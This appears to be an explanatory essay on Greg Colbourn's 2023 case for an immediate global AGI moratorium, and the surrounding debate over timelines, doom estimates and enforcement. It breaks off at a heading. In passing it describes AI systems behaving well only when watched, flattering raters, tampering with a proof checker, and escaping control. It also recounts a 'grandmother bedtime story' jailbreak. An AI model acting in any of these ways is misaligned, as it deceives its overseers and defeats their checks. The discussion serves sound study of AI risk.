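# Greg Colbourn's argument for an immediate global moratorium on AGI

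## Colbourn's posts and the 2023 campaigns to pause or stop AI

In 2023 Greg Colbourn argued that the whole world should immediately stop developing artificial general intelligence and not resume until experts broadly agreed that it was safe. Colbourn had founded the EA Hotel, now called CEEALAR, in 2018. It is a house in Blackpool, England, where people can live cheaply while they study or do research. "EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Most of the debate over the proposal took place on the movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, and some took place on LessWrong, a related site with a long history of discussing the dangers of AI.

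Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, and superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything. Colbourn did not much care exactly where the line for AGI falls. He thought the danger depended on whether a system could speed up AI research, because such a system could help build a stronger successor. Timelines are estimates of when AGI will arrive. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that its developers, or humanity, intend.

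In *P(doom|AGI) is high* (2023), Colbourn put the probability of doom at roughly 90% if somebody builds AGI. The vertical bar in the title means "given", so the estimate doesn't cover how likely AGI is to be built, and he told a commenter on the post that he was "reasonably optimistic" about people not building it. His meaning of "doom" shifted a little over the year. In May he accepted a broad definition from the philosopher Toby Ord, under which humanity loses most of its potential, though he mostly pictured everyone dead. By October he meant human extinction.

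### From a question in March to the October post

The series began with a short post in late March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model open to the public. Colbourn asked who else thought it was time to aim for a global moratorium on AGI research. He was considering ending every comment with "AGI research cessandum est" (AGI research must stop), a reference to Cato the Elder, who is said to have ended his Roman Senate speeches by calling for the destruction of Carthage.

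One reader worried that a loud movement of people who knew little about AI would make it easy for opponents to dismiss every call for a slowdown, including the well-grounded ones. Another proposed a narrower ban on training new large models, since training takes a lot of computing power, which governments could police more easily than ideas. Colbourn thought such a ban could help, but he also wanted a taboo like the one around human cloning, because he expected people to get around any limit on computing power.

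On 30 March, when Colbourn was not yet relying on a moratorium alone, he posted a long piece titled "Recruit the World's best for AGI Alignment". By May he was calling a crash programme on alignment "last year's best plan", to be run alongside a pause rather than in place of one.

On 21 April, Colbourn (2023) asked in *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) what people who put the chance of doom at 1 to 10% thought was happening in the other 90 to 99% of cases. He asked for mechanisms, and a day later for detailed stories of how things go right, because he knew plenty of stories about doom and hardly any about good outcomes. He found none of the early answers satisfactory, and in *P(doom|AGI) is high* he offered up to $1,000 for a detailed technical argument that the chance of doom is 10% or lower.

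That post went up on 2 May as the companion to a longer one, "AGI rising", which Colbourn had published 23 minutes earlier. The slogan "Global moratorium on AGI, now" comes from the longer post, where it closes two sections, and he later added it to his forum profile. He says he wrote the post in about two days, with one round of feedback.

A commenter on the companion post asked Colbourn to lay out his arguments as premises and conclusions, and he conceded that the post needed a rewrite. *Timelines are short, p(doom) is high* (Colbourn, 2023), published on 12 October, gives the fullest version of his case. Its headings outline the argument that AGI is at most a few years away, that it would probably kill everyone, and that a global stop is the only reasonable hope.

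### Who asked for a pause, and who for a stop

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, opened the public campaign with the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, and if the laboratories did not agree to it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. The letter explicitly did not call for a halt to AI development in general.

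The letter is dated 22 March but became public about a week later. Kahn (2023) reported the first signatories on 29 March in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. By 5 May the Future of Life Institute had counted 27,565 signatures, and the total is now 31,810. Colbourn wrote that he signed on the first day, and he added a note to his March post welcoming the letter: "I'm much more hopeful than I was yesterday."

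Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superintelligence for some twenty years, did not sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In a TIME article on 29 March, he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large clusters of GPUs (the chips that train AI), cap the computing power anyone may use for training, and lower the cap over the years as algorithms become more efficient. He wrote that they should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of a nuclear exchange. Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky replied in a note two days later that he meant accepting the risk of another country's retaliation, and added that he did not expect anyone to adopt the plan.

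Colbourn called the article "a watershed moment" and said he had cried. He wanted his own post to sound more hopeful, because he did not share the author's resignation and had a list of things for people to do.

Groups formed around the same demands. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in May 2023 and later commented on a draft of Colbourn's October post. For its protest on 1 November at Bletchley Park, where the British government was holding its AI Safety Summit, PauseAI (2023) went further than its name suggests and urged politicians and delegates to ban the creation of superintelligent AI immediately. In San Francisco, the activist Holly Elmore led protests at Meta's office, starting in September.

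On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a single sentence for people to sign: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. PauseAI cited it at Bletchley Park as the view of hundreds of AI scientists. The statement didn't call for a pause or a stop, so the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were able to sign it without promising to slow anything down. Colbourn and the executives he accused of running a "suicide race" could therefore both endorse its description of the danger.

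By the autumn "pause" could mean almost anything from a six-month delay to a permanent ban. In September Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted an AI Pause Debate on the EA Forum, and the blogger Scott Alexander wrote it up the month after. Alexander (2023), in *Pause For Thought*, sorted the positions into five:

- A simple pause starts now and lasts six months or perhaps somewhat longer. This was FLI's request, and the organisers could find nobody to defend it. Alexander thought people had signed the letter to show support for one or another of the stronger positions it compromised between.
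- A surgical pause comes just before AI turns dangerous, when alignment researchers have the most advanced systems to study, and lasts no longer than the lead over less careful rivals allows.
- A regulatory pause lasts until governments have an agency that can vet frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. David Manheim proposed a version modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration.
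- A total stop has no end date. Rob Bensinger defended it, and Alexander saw it as the backdrop to Elmore's case for taking the issue to the public.
- No pause at all was the position of Nora Belrose, who expected a pause to backfire.

Colbourn supports a total stop, and he took the word "stop" from Alexander's list. A draft of his October post had called for an "indefinite global pause", but after reading Alexander he decided that "a stop (and restart when safe)" was cleaner and easier to tell apart from the other positions. He had held the same position in substance since May, when he asked for a worldwide halt to training any model larger than GPT-4, possibly a return to the level of GPT-3, and strict limits on computing power and data until developers could show that a system was "100% aligned", a condition that no six-month pause could have met.

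Colbourn cited Yudkowsky's article as a forceful statement of the same position, but the two disagreed about how to maintain a moratorium. Yudkowsky was willing to use force against countries that stayed outside the agreement. Colbourn wanted to rely on inspectors monitoring chips as they do uranium, and on a taboo strong enough that few people would want to cheat. He also wanted the agreement to include a procedure for resuming development.

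Alexander's distinction between a pause and a stop was less clear among protesters. Elmore wrote to him that he had taken his distinctions too much from the opponents. She explained that she and PauseAI mostly wanted a long pause, during which alignment research might succeed or governments might write effective rules, and people would at least stay alive if alignment turned out to be impossible. That is hard to tell apart from Colbourn's stop. The Future of Life Institute moved in the same direction, calling in a 2025 statement for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for building it. Colbourn's October conditions were nearly the same, except that he required only one of them to be met.

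### The quarrel over "AGI rising"

In May, Colbourn told his readers to drop everything else until the problem was fixed. He urged them to write to politicians, organise petitions, join demonstrations, make memes, donate to advocacy groups and consider civil disobedience. He planned to sell a good part of his own assets for the cause and asked others who were earning or investing in order to donate to consider doing the same. He thought people just starting out in alignment research should consider switching to advocacy unless they were geniuses, because without a pause their work would come too late. He also advised against hedging in public, saying that caveats could go in a footnote or wait until someone asked.

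Readers on the EA Forum received Colbourn's post fairly well. Their votes have given it 68 points, compared with 13 for its companion post. On LessWrong, where he posted a copy the next day, the score fell to −5 within an hour. It had risen to 13, from 24 votes, when he complained about it, and it later reached 25.

Ulisse Mini explained one of the downvotes. Some of the suggested tactics looked counterproductive to him, and he was afraid of people "flailing" by spreading bad arguments, polarising the issue and doing harm with good intentions. He would have been more comfortable with a warning in bold. The post does have a paragraph on downside risk, in which Colbourn admits that many efforts to reduce the danger have already backfired, but it comes after the long list of actions. Colbourn replied that self-regulation by the industry had failed. He compared alignment researchers to climate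 scientists and his own side to climate activists, and he doubted that any group of activists could do as much damage as the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic had done. That may be true, but it doesn't answer Mini's point, since the harm other people have done is no evidence that a particular tactic will help. Mini tentatively approved of activism and of getting governments to step in, and asked only which of his specific objections Colbourn rejected.

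A second critic challenged Colbourn's evidence. Colbourn had written that GPT-4, in the hands of curious but reckless academics, would lead to more efficient AI and so to the next generation of models, and he had linked two papers in support. The critic looked them up. In one, researchers used GPT-4 to search for better neural network designs, but only on small image datasets, because the search would be enormously expensive on larger ones. In the other, researchers combined GPT-4 with a classical planning program to solve problems such as rearranging piles of blocks, which AI researchers had worked on since the 1970s. Neither paper showed that anyone was reckless or that a successor to GPT-4 was close. The critic wrote that if Colbourn's sentence was typical, the post was a "gish gallop", the debating trick of making more weak arguments than anyone has time to answer.

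Colbourn answered that he was making only three arguments (AGI is near, alignment is not ready, AGI is dangerous) and that the danger was in what researchers might do with such methods a few months later. He asked what would happen when someone massively scaled up the design search. "Probably nothing, honestly," the critic replied, since GPT-4 had done about as well on the benchmark as older search methods. The critic was right about these two papers, because Colbourn was basing a forecast on results that did not support it. The critic also sensibly advised him to put forward his few strongest arguments, so that readers would not judge the case by its weakest argument and someone could show him where he was wrong.

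The votes upset Colbourn more than the arguments did. He pointed out that the highest-scoring LessWrong post of all time, a list of reasons why AGI will kill everyone, had 827 points, while his own post about doing something to prevent it had 13. He concluded that the site's readers were allergic to anything remotely political and would rather lie down and die. "I'm done," he wrote. But his own figures also included an essay on how to slow AGI down, which ranked seventh on the all-time list with 609 points and had more points per vote than the top post, so LessWrong readers were evidently willing to upvote that idea. Another commenter suggested that many of the people voting him down agreed that something should be done but disliked the tone or the particular actions.

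The tone also bothered people on the EA Forum, the friendlier site. One reader thought that fear was driving much of the discussion and hindering sober analysis. The reader expected slogans like "Global moratorium on AGI, now" to persuade fewer people there than a careful study of the reasons for and against. Colbourn replied that he felt like a character in *Don't Look Up*, the film in which two astronomers cannot get anyone to take an approaching comet seriously.

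Colbourn later gave $180,000 to PauseAI's American and global organisations and announced that he would step down as director of CEEALAR to spend more time on the campaign. He wrote on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum that such efforts were "pretty much the only way" to survive the next five to ten years. When readers marked their disagreement, he conceded that he had been "too hyperbolic for the EA Forum" and put the probability of the claim at about 80%. More recently, he has left the EA movement over what he describes as its opposition to a pause and its support for Anthropic.

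## The case for stopping AGI development everywhere at once

The headings of Colbourn's October post read almost like the premises that the commenter had asked him for. In order, they come to this:

1. Within about five years, developers will have AI that is as good at AI research as the best engineers, and no shortage of chips or data will prevent it.
2. That AI will soon lead to superintelligence, which will be able to act in the physical world.
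3. People can survive superintelligence only if they first solve four different safety problems almost perfectly, and they are nowhere near solving any of them.
4. If anybody builds AGI soon, it will therefore probably kill everyone.
5. Safety research could catch up during a stop, provided the stop is worldwide and has no end date. The other plans are all worse.
6. So the world should stop developing frontier AI now.

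Colbourn had made much the same argument in May, in *AGI rising*, with shorter deadlines and fewer calculations. He wrote then that AGI was "basically here" and that humanity might have only months to get it under control. In October he wrote that AGI was 0 to 5 years away and showed how he had arrived at most of that range.

### Ten times as much computing every year

The forecast depends on effective compute, which is the number of calculations in a training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP) and adjusted upward for better algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same result from half as many calculations, each calculation counts as two. Colbourn took his growth rates from the research group Epoch, which found that the calculations in leading training runs were growing 4.2-fold a year and that algorithms were becoming 2.5 times as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these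 rates mean that effective compute grows 10.5-fold a year.

Colbourn put GPT-4 at 10^25 FLOP in 2022. Growing 10.5 times a year, that figure would reach about 10^28 in 2025 (10^25 × 10.5^3) and about 10^31 in 2028. These totals include gains from better algorithms, so by 2025 developers would have to run only about 74 times as many calculations as for GPT-4 (4.2^3). Better algorithms would supply the remaining factor of 16.

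Colbourn thought 10^28 to 10^31 was "probably AGI". He expected near-perfect performance on human-level tasks somewhere in that range, partly because of an extrapolation of scores on MMLU, a test of 57 subjects on which 90% represents expert human level. He also cited Ajeya Cotra's "Bio Anchors" report, which estimates the compute needed for human-level AI by comparison with biology. Two of its hypotheses give estimates of about 10^28 and 10^31. Neither source shows that a model in this range could do AI research, the ability Colbourn considered decisive.

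The years 2025 and 2028 are two and five years after the October post, the "delivery time" Colbourn gave for an AGI he thought was already on its way. His range probably starts at zero because he believed that someone willing to spend $10 billion could train a 10^28 model within months, without waiting for the trend. In May he had thought $10 billion would buy 100 times GPT-4's compute, which is only 10^27.

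Colbourn checked the projection against what companies were planning. Inflection, a start-up, claimed it would have 100 times GPT-4's compute within 18 months. Google might have a cluster capable of 10^21 operations a second by 2025, and running it for four months (10^7 seconds) would give 10^28 FLOP before any gains from algorithms. With those gains, he estimated 10^29 FLOP, ten times the trend.

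Training also requires data, and some researchers expected high-quality text to run out. In May, Colbourn answered that Google could listen in on people's phones. Three billion Android phones, each picking up 3,300 words a day, would collect about 10 trillion words daily, roughly ten times his estimate of GPT-4's whole training set. A commenter doubted that such material would much improve a model's ability to write code. The October post omits this idea and relies on video, synthetic data and specialised AI systems that can generate expert examples for a larger model to learn from. Colbourn also cited Epoch's estimate of only a 20% chance that a data shortage would significantly slow the growth of AI training by 2040. He argued, correctly, that learning from less data must be possible because people need far less than language models do, but this doesn't show how soon machines will be able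 to do the same.

Another objection is that taking over the world takes a lot of slow physical trial and error. Colbourn replied that humans had managed it, and that an AI could move faster by hacking machinery and weapons, persuading people, or using robots and biotechnology.

### From AI research to superintelligence

Colbourn's "Ilya Threshold", named after Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, is the point at which an AI is as good at AI engineering as a top engineer. Past that point, AI can rapidly speed up its own development. He also allowed for a shorter route, in which a system is good enough at science and engineering to be dangerous without improving itself.

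*AGI rising* gives a timetable for AI escaping human control. In its scenario, academics use GPT-4 to find more efficient designs, or Google DeepMind trains a stronger model, and the result is a system Colbourn calls NextAI. Enthusiasts connect it to planning software and plug-ins, get computing power by raising money or hacking, and have NextAI2 within weeks. NextAI2 leads to NextAI3 in days and NextAI3 to NextAI4 in hours, and by then the machines are in control. The LessWrong critic who looked up the two GPT-4 papers had a good objection to the academics' role, but it doesn't apply to the Google DeepMind version. By October, Colbourn's argument no longer included these time estimates and kept only the threshold.

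One commenter in April expected no runaway progress without better chips, even if AI did a thousand years' worth of incremental software work in a decade. Colbourn (2023), in *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low*, answered that about fifty years of software development had been enough to get from nothing to GPT-4. The commenter replied that transistor density had grown ten-million-fold over those fifty years. Colbourn's own growth rates partly support the commenter, since his figure of 10.5 is the product of 4.2 from more computing and 2.5 from better algorithms, and an AI that improves only algorithms would increase only the smaller factor. But Colbourn thought that much of the existing hardware was under-used, and guessed that AI could immediately exploit at least 100 times more computing power from it.

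### Four problems, any one of which is enough

Colbourn's case for doom starts from four unsolved problems. In May he called them components of alignment, and in October he called them components of "x-safety", meaning safety from extinction. The later name is better because two of the problems would remain even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted.

- Outer alignment means choosing a goal, or a method of training, that captures what people really want. If a company trains an assistant on users' ratings and it learns to flatter them, the ratings were a bad target.
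- Inner alignment means getting the system to adopt the intended goal. Even with perfect ratings, the assistant might learn to behave well only when someone is checking.
- Misuse is what happens when a person gives an obedient AI a murderous task.
- Coordination is the problem of many companies, governments and AI systems acting at once, each of which may be safe on its own while together they race or fight. The LessWrong post *alignment is not all you need* puts coordination first among the challenges that would be left if researchers solved alignment perfectly.

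Colbourn calls the four problems disjunctive, which means that failing at any one of them is enough for doom. The chance of survival is therefore the chance of succeeding at all four, which is found by multiplying the individual probabilities if the problems are independent. To use invented numbers, an 80% chance of success at each problem gives a 41% chance of succeeding at all four (0.8^4), and 95% at each gives 81%. If the chance of success at each is about 56%, the chance of doom is 90%.

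Multiplying the probabilities is only right if the safeguards are independent. If one breakthrough solved several problems together, four safeguards that each have an 80% chance of holding could all hold up to 80% of the time. The argument also requires each failure to be fatal by itself, which Colbourn mostly assumes.

Colbourn wants the solutions to be nearly perfect because a superintelligence would find any remaining gap. He thinks today's methods look adequate only because today's models are weak. Users had got chatbots to give them a napalm recipe by asking for it as a bedtime story from their grandmother. If the trick had produced actual napalm, he wrote, everyone would see how poor the protection was. A newer technique that blocked about 90% of such tricks didn't impress him either, because a terrorist can try ten times. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of working, the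 chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 65%.

In a footnote, Colbourn considered the objection that parents don't pass on their values perfectly either and humanity has survived. He thought the comparison failed because no generation has had such a power advantage over the one before it, and because the first superintelligence would probably come to dominate everything else. People would have to survive its initial growth before they could put any second line of defence in place.

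Alignment may also have no solution. Colbourn could think of no species that had controlled a more intelligent one indefinitely. He hoped that if researchers proved alignment impossible, the proof would help secure a moratorium.

Colbourn puts the probability of doom at 90%, a figure he did not reach by multiplying probabilities. He attributed nearly all of the other 10% to what he called exotic factors, such as the world being a simulation or morality being objective, which might save humanity but which nobody should rely on. When a reader remarked that he hadn't argued for a number as high as 90% in the October post, Colbourn replied that he was arguing there for doom as the default outcome, and that "high" could reasonably mean anything above 50%. His argument is therefore better judged by whether it supports a probability above 50% than by whether it supports 90%.

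Colbourn bet money on his estimates. Vasco Grilo, who put the chance of human extinction at around one in ten million a year, calculated in 2024 that Colbourn's figures implied even odds of extinction within about 3.7 years, assuming a 75% chance of AGI within five. Grilo offered to pay him $10,000 immediately if Colbourn would pay back $19,000 should humanity still exist at the end of 2027. Colbourn agreed, planning to give the money to PauseAI, and in June Grilo reported a bet of €10,000. Another reader pointed out that an ordinary loan would serve the same purpose, since Colbourn wouldn't have to repay it if humanity went extinct.

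### Terms for stopping and restarting

Colbourn's demands in May were not quite consistent. They included a halt on models larger than GPT-4, but also limits on computing power and data that would rule out anything stronger than GPT-3 until no prompt could get undesirable behaviour out of it. Taken literally, those limits would have required withdrawing GPT-4 as well. *AGI rising* calls for more than 100 million people around the world to demand these measures and for the UN Security Council to back them. Colbourn's model was the response to Covid, when governments shut down much of ordinary life within weeks.

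The October terms are less dramatic and reflect more thought about how the stop would end. Colbourn accepted that it might begin in one country, for a limited time, or with existing laws, as long as the aim was an indefinite global stop. Development could resume once nearly all experts agreed that it was safe, or once the world had voted for it. The vote could go ahead even if experts still put the risk of extinction at 1% or 10%, since people might want AGI to solve some other problem or prefer to gamble on utopia. Ideally, he wanted both expert agreement and a vote. He wanted the original treaty to set out how to decide when development could resume, and he hoped Britain's AI Safety Summit would be a first step towards such a treaty.

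In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett warned about compute overhang, in which computing power builds up during a pause and capabilities could jump almost overnight when it ends. Colbourn thought worries of this kind assumed that governments would lift every limit at once. He proposed that they raise the limits gradually and test systems at each stage.

Colbourn thought that during a moratorium, researchers could work on the safety of existing models for at least five years before running short of useful projects. He noted that the alignment researchers Alexander had spoken to still had plenty of work to do on GPT-4.

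Colbourn compares chips to uranium and large clusters to enriched uranium, partly because too large a cluster might "reach criticality" and set off an intelligence explosion. The comparison also extends to enforcement, since there are few large chip manufacturers and few owners of big data centres, so inspectors would know where to look. *Pause For Thought* describes a similar scheme, in which governments monitor high-performance chips at home, refuse to export them to countries that stay outside the agreement, and otherwise rely on the kind of diplomatic pressure used with nuclear treaties.

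As chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, a dangerous training run might eventually be possible on far more modest equipment. Colbourn therefore wanted to control hardware research too, and to build restrictions into computers, which already report a lot of data about their use. But he was counting mostly on a taboo against AGI research. He argued that preventing human cloning doesn't take a global police state because people find it abhorrent, and that they could come to feel the same way about AGI research.

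A commenter doubted that anyone could create such a taboo within a very few years. Colbourn replied that this was unnecessary because, if AGI was close, only the leading laboratories and massive data centres could build it, and regulators could deal with those. He thought the taboo would matter later, when more people had the means to build AGI. This approach is sensible, but it relies entirely on governments for the first few years.

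### If the risk is only 10%

For readers who found 90% absurd, Colbourn also argued from a 10% chance of extinction, which amounts to 800 million expected deaths with about eight billion people alive. He used that figure in May and rounded it to a billion in October. It averages a 10% chance that everybody dies and a 90% chance that nobody does. He knew people in AI and in effective altruism who would happily play Russian roulette for a shot at utopia, and he thought it outrageous for them to make everyone else play. When another reader suggested resting the case on a 1% risk, which would upset fewer people, he agreed that the argument might still work but preferred to say what he believed.

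He added that the public did not want smarter-than-human AI. His evidence was mostly a survey of Americans, and he acknowledged in a footnote that people elsewhere might be keener on it.

This argument is easier to accept than the main one because it doesn't depend on short timelines or on the four problems. Strictly speaking, though, it supports holding a vote. If most of the world chose the gamble, development could go ahead on Colbourn's own terms.

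Colbourn thought people would give up little by waiting. Nobody knew how to make superintelligence safe, so in his view its benefits were speculative and could not be weighed against the risk. Medicine and the fight against poverty were already making progress with ordinary research and narrower AI, and he expected even a cure for ageing to arrive without AGI, though somewhat later. He compared going ahead to driving through red lights to reach a holiday a few minutes sooner.

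### Why he rejected the alternatives

AI companies argued that they needed more capable models to do good alignment research. Colbourn thought this argument was suspiciously convenient for their finances. He called responsible scaling, under which a developer ties further growth to safety measures, "basically an oxymoron" with AGI so close. He also objected to conditional pauses because they rely on someone noticing in time that a system is nearly dangerous.

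Colbourn objected that a crash programme on alignment, such as the Superalignment project OpenAI had announced that summer, meant trying to solve a problem by a deadline when no solution was known, even in theory. He had argued in May that handing the research to AI would not help, because the first AI in the chain would itself have to be aligned well enough for people to trust its work. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute suggested checking a superintelligence's plans with a separate proof checker, but Colbourn asked what would stop the superintelligence from tampering with the checker's hardware.

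Some alignment researchers had discussed a "pivotal act", in which the first group with a sufficiently aligned AI uses it to do something drastic that prevents anyone else from building a dangerous one. Colbourn objected that even this requires some minimum of alignment, and he thought it hubristic to expect such an act to end well.

The remaining option was to wait for a disaster to frighten governments into acting. Colbourn thought this might well happen, given Chernobyl and Covid, but he refused to treat it as a plan because there might be no warning, or the first disaster might already have put humanity on an irreversible path to extinction.

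## Is AGI near, and would it probably kill everyone?

Several people who argued with Colbourn in 2023 also wanted AI development to slow down. They disputed his reasons, which were that AGI would arrive within about five years and would then probably kill everyone.

### Doubts about short timelines

Commenting on Colbourn's October post, John Halstead cited a survey by Michael and colleagues in which language researchers generally doubted that scaling (training ever larger models of the same kind) would lead to human-level AI. Halstead thought it might, and wasn't sure why the experts disagreed. Colbourn replied that they had answered in May and June 2022, before GPT-4, and predicted that a new survey would find significantly more agreement. Another reader, Chris Leong, asked whether scaling would be enough when combined with small technical improvements and creative prompting. That question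 fits Colbourn's forecast better, because his growth rates included better algorithms as well as bigger training runs.

Benjamin M. objected to Colbourn's claim that GPT-4 was roughly human-level at language. He argued that the exams Colbourn cited closely resembled past papers in the training data, and that GPT-4 had still done very badly on English literature and competitive programming. He thought the labour market was a better guide, and there GPT-4 couldn't outcompete people even though it cost far less. Colbourn answered that the right comparison was with the median human across all languages, that most of the failures people posted came from older models, and that he had heard of people using GPT-4 for parts of their jobs.

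Those anecdotes were thin, and Benjamin M. was right to prefer the market to exams. But the market has since moved in Colbourn's direction, at least in programming. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that coding agents had "exploded in usefulness and popularity". (This is Brendan Halstead, not the John Halstead of the forum thread.)

Colbourn had more trouble answering doubts about a fast takeoff, meaning a rapid climb from AGI to superintelligence. One reader pointed out in May that hardware progress had slowed, and that being able to afford the next generation of AI didn't mean it would set off an intelligence explosion. Colbourn thought there was already enough hardware for disaster, and that anyone who wanted to gamble on systems 100 times larger should have to show that they were safe. That is a reasonable view about who should bear the burden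 of proof, but it doesn't show that a fast takeoff is likely. In the thread under Colbourn's April question, a commenter called yefreitor expected scaling to end in a moderately superhuman AI, as dangerous as a civilisation of immortal geniuses but still deterred by the threat of nuclear retaliation.

### His forecasts in December 2026

In May 2023, Colbourn warned that humanity might have only months left to act. Forty-three months later, AI companies still need human researchers and governments can still regulate them. He hedged the deadline with "might", but he was wrong that AGI was "basically here".

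His October forecast of two to five years runs from October 2025 to October 2028, so 22 months remain. The early end has already proved wrong. It rested on his projection of 10^28 FLOP for 2025, which is hard to check because it includes an estimate of how much algorithms have improved. If developers did reach that figure on schedule, it was not enough to produce the expected abilities. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, were still waiting for an "automated coder", meaning AI good enough that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Kokotajlo's median date for it had just moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

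The later end of the range looks much more plausible. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They mean, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Either development would put AI past the level of a top engineer, which is Colbourn's threshold.

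Their main evidence came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4%.

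This relies heavily on one estimate about one company, and METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. The group's forecasts are also volatile. As recently as August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them.

Other people expect a longer wait. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50% (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel, 2026). Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Patel himself expects superintelligence by 2030 (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel, 2026). The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan takes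 self-improving AI seriously but doubts that it will transform the world overnight. He argued that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work (*What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan, 2026).

Erdil was the sceptic in that debate, and 20% is high for a sceptic. The event he was forecasting is more extreme than the arrival of AGI, and its deadline is less than three months after Colbourn's. AGI by October 2028 is far from certain, but it is likely enough for the rest of Colbourn's argument to matter.

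The speed of the takeoff is a separate question, and there is some early evidence on it. If METR is right, AI already speeds up AI research, which was Colbourn's test for danger, and progress at one company has roughly doubled in speed. That is much slower than in his May scenario, where the gap between generations soon shrank to hours, but he could fairly answer that AI hasn't yet matched a top engineer.

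### Reasons to expect survival

Matthew Barnett gave the most detailed answer to Colbourn's April question about how things might go well. In his scenario, AI improves without any sudden jump much larger than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so researchers roughly know what is coming. Politicians pass wide-ranging laws and monitor computing power before AI can take over. Companies spend many billions on safety to pass government audits. Training mostly produces friendly AI, because being good is usually simpler for a system than lying, and the remaining misalignment is slight. Competition then pushes people to hand every kind of job to AI, including management. AI ends up running the world, and humans retire, most of them better off than people were in 2023.

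Barnett put the chance of a sudden takeover that quickly kills everyone below 10%, and the chance of extinction or disempowerment from any cause somewhat higher. Colbourn called the scenario "brittle", because even subtle misalignment could destroy nearly all the value of the future. In November he found a story of doom that Barnett had written in May. It starts in almost the same way, with people retiring and handing power to slightly misaligned AIs, but then the AIs' values drift until they stop obeying. Barnett thought this "somewhat likely" but gave it less than even odds, mainly because people could ask AI to foresee the problem and suggest remedies.

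Comparing the two stories makes Barnett's optimism look fragile, but it doesn't justify an estimate of 90%. Also, by October Colbourn used "doom" to mean extinction, whereas Barnett's bad ending might leave people alive but powerless.

A commenter on *P(doom|AGI) is high* found the weak point in the argument from four unsolved problems. To call the problems disjunctive, Colbourn had to show that failure at each one would probably be fatal even if people succeeded at the other three. The commenter thought he had not shown this for any of them. Colbourn replied that nobody was close to solving any of the four and that a critic would have to defeat them all. But failing to solve a problem isn't necessarily fatal. If every AI obeyed its owner and the major powers cooperated, terrorists who got hold of the technology might still kill a great many people, but Colbourn would need a further argument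 to show that they would kill everyone.

The commenter also asked what was wrong with a well-known report by Joseph Carlsmith, who, like many of the report's reviewers, had put the chance of doom at 10% or less. Colbourn said that they assumed people would be fine by default and then listed what had to go wrong. He assumed the opposite and defended this by comparing alignment to a lottery. A ticket either wins or loses, but that doesn't make the odds even, and he argued that nearly all the goals an AI might have are bad for people.

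Another reader answered that developers aim for good goals rather than choosing them at random, and that their early failures are survivable because early systems are too weak to cause a catastrophe. Colbourn replied that developers would have to get it right the first time with a dangerous system, and that OpenAI had spent six months trying to align GPT-4 and failed. The reader is right that developers aim for good goals, which the lottery comparison ignores. It is still unclear whether practice on weak systems carries over to strong ones.

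Richard Ngo, whom Colbourn had cited in May for lamenting the lack of good rebuttals to the case for AI risk, joined the October thread six months late. He thought neither side could explain the mechanism behind its predictions. He considered Colbourn's line about doom flowing through the tiniest crack a vague intuition, as were the opposing ideas that AGI will help with many tasks, that collusion is hard and that people will get more scared over time. Colbourn thought his claim followed from the unsolved problems and the power of superintelligence, and that it should be possible to formalise it. Ngo replied that nobody had come close to doing so, and that the most obvious explanation was that nobody could. This is a serious objection to being 90% confident of doom, but a much weaker objection to being worried about it.

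The forum user titotal doubted that even a very capable AI could conquer the world, especially if it started from nothing and its opponents could constantly inspect its brain. Colbourn answered that such access is nearly useless because researchers understand so little of what they see. He added that an AI wouldn't need to be all-powerful, because human-level hackers copied a million times and sped up a million times could destroy civilisation. A third commenter thought partial access would still help, just as live data from probes in an enemy general's brain would help an army.

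In October titotal argued that extinction and utopia were both unlikely, and that AGI might instead stall at human level, stay expensive and buggy, serve a few world leaders, or rebel too early and lose. Colbourn didn't reply to that comment, but he had answered a similar list in April, in which titotal imagined uploading the mind of a flat-Earther. The upload would count as a general intelligence but be too muddled to kill everyone. Colbourn thought it might not stay a flat-Earther for long with access to the world's sensors and thousands of subjective years to think every month. Titotal also suggested that a few high-profile disasters might persuade the world to ban AGI, and Colbourn said he hoped so.

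### How 90% compares with other estimates

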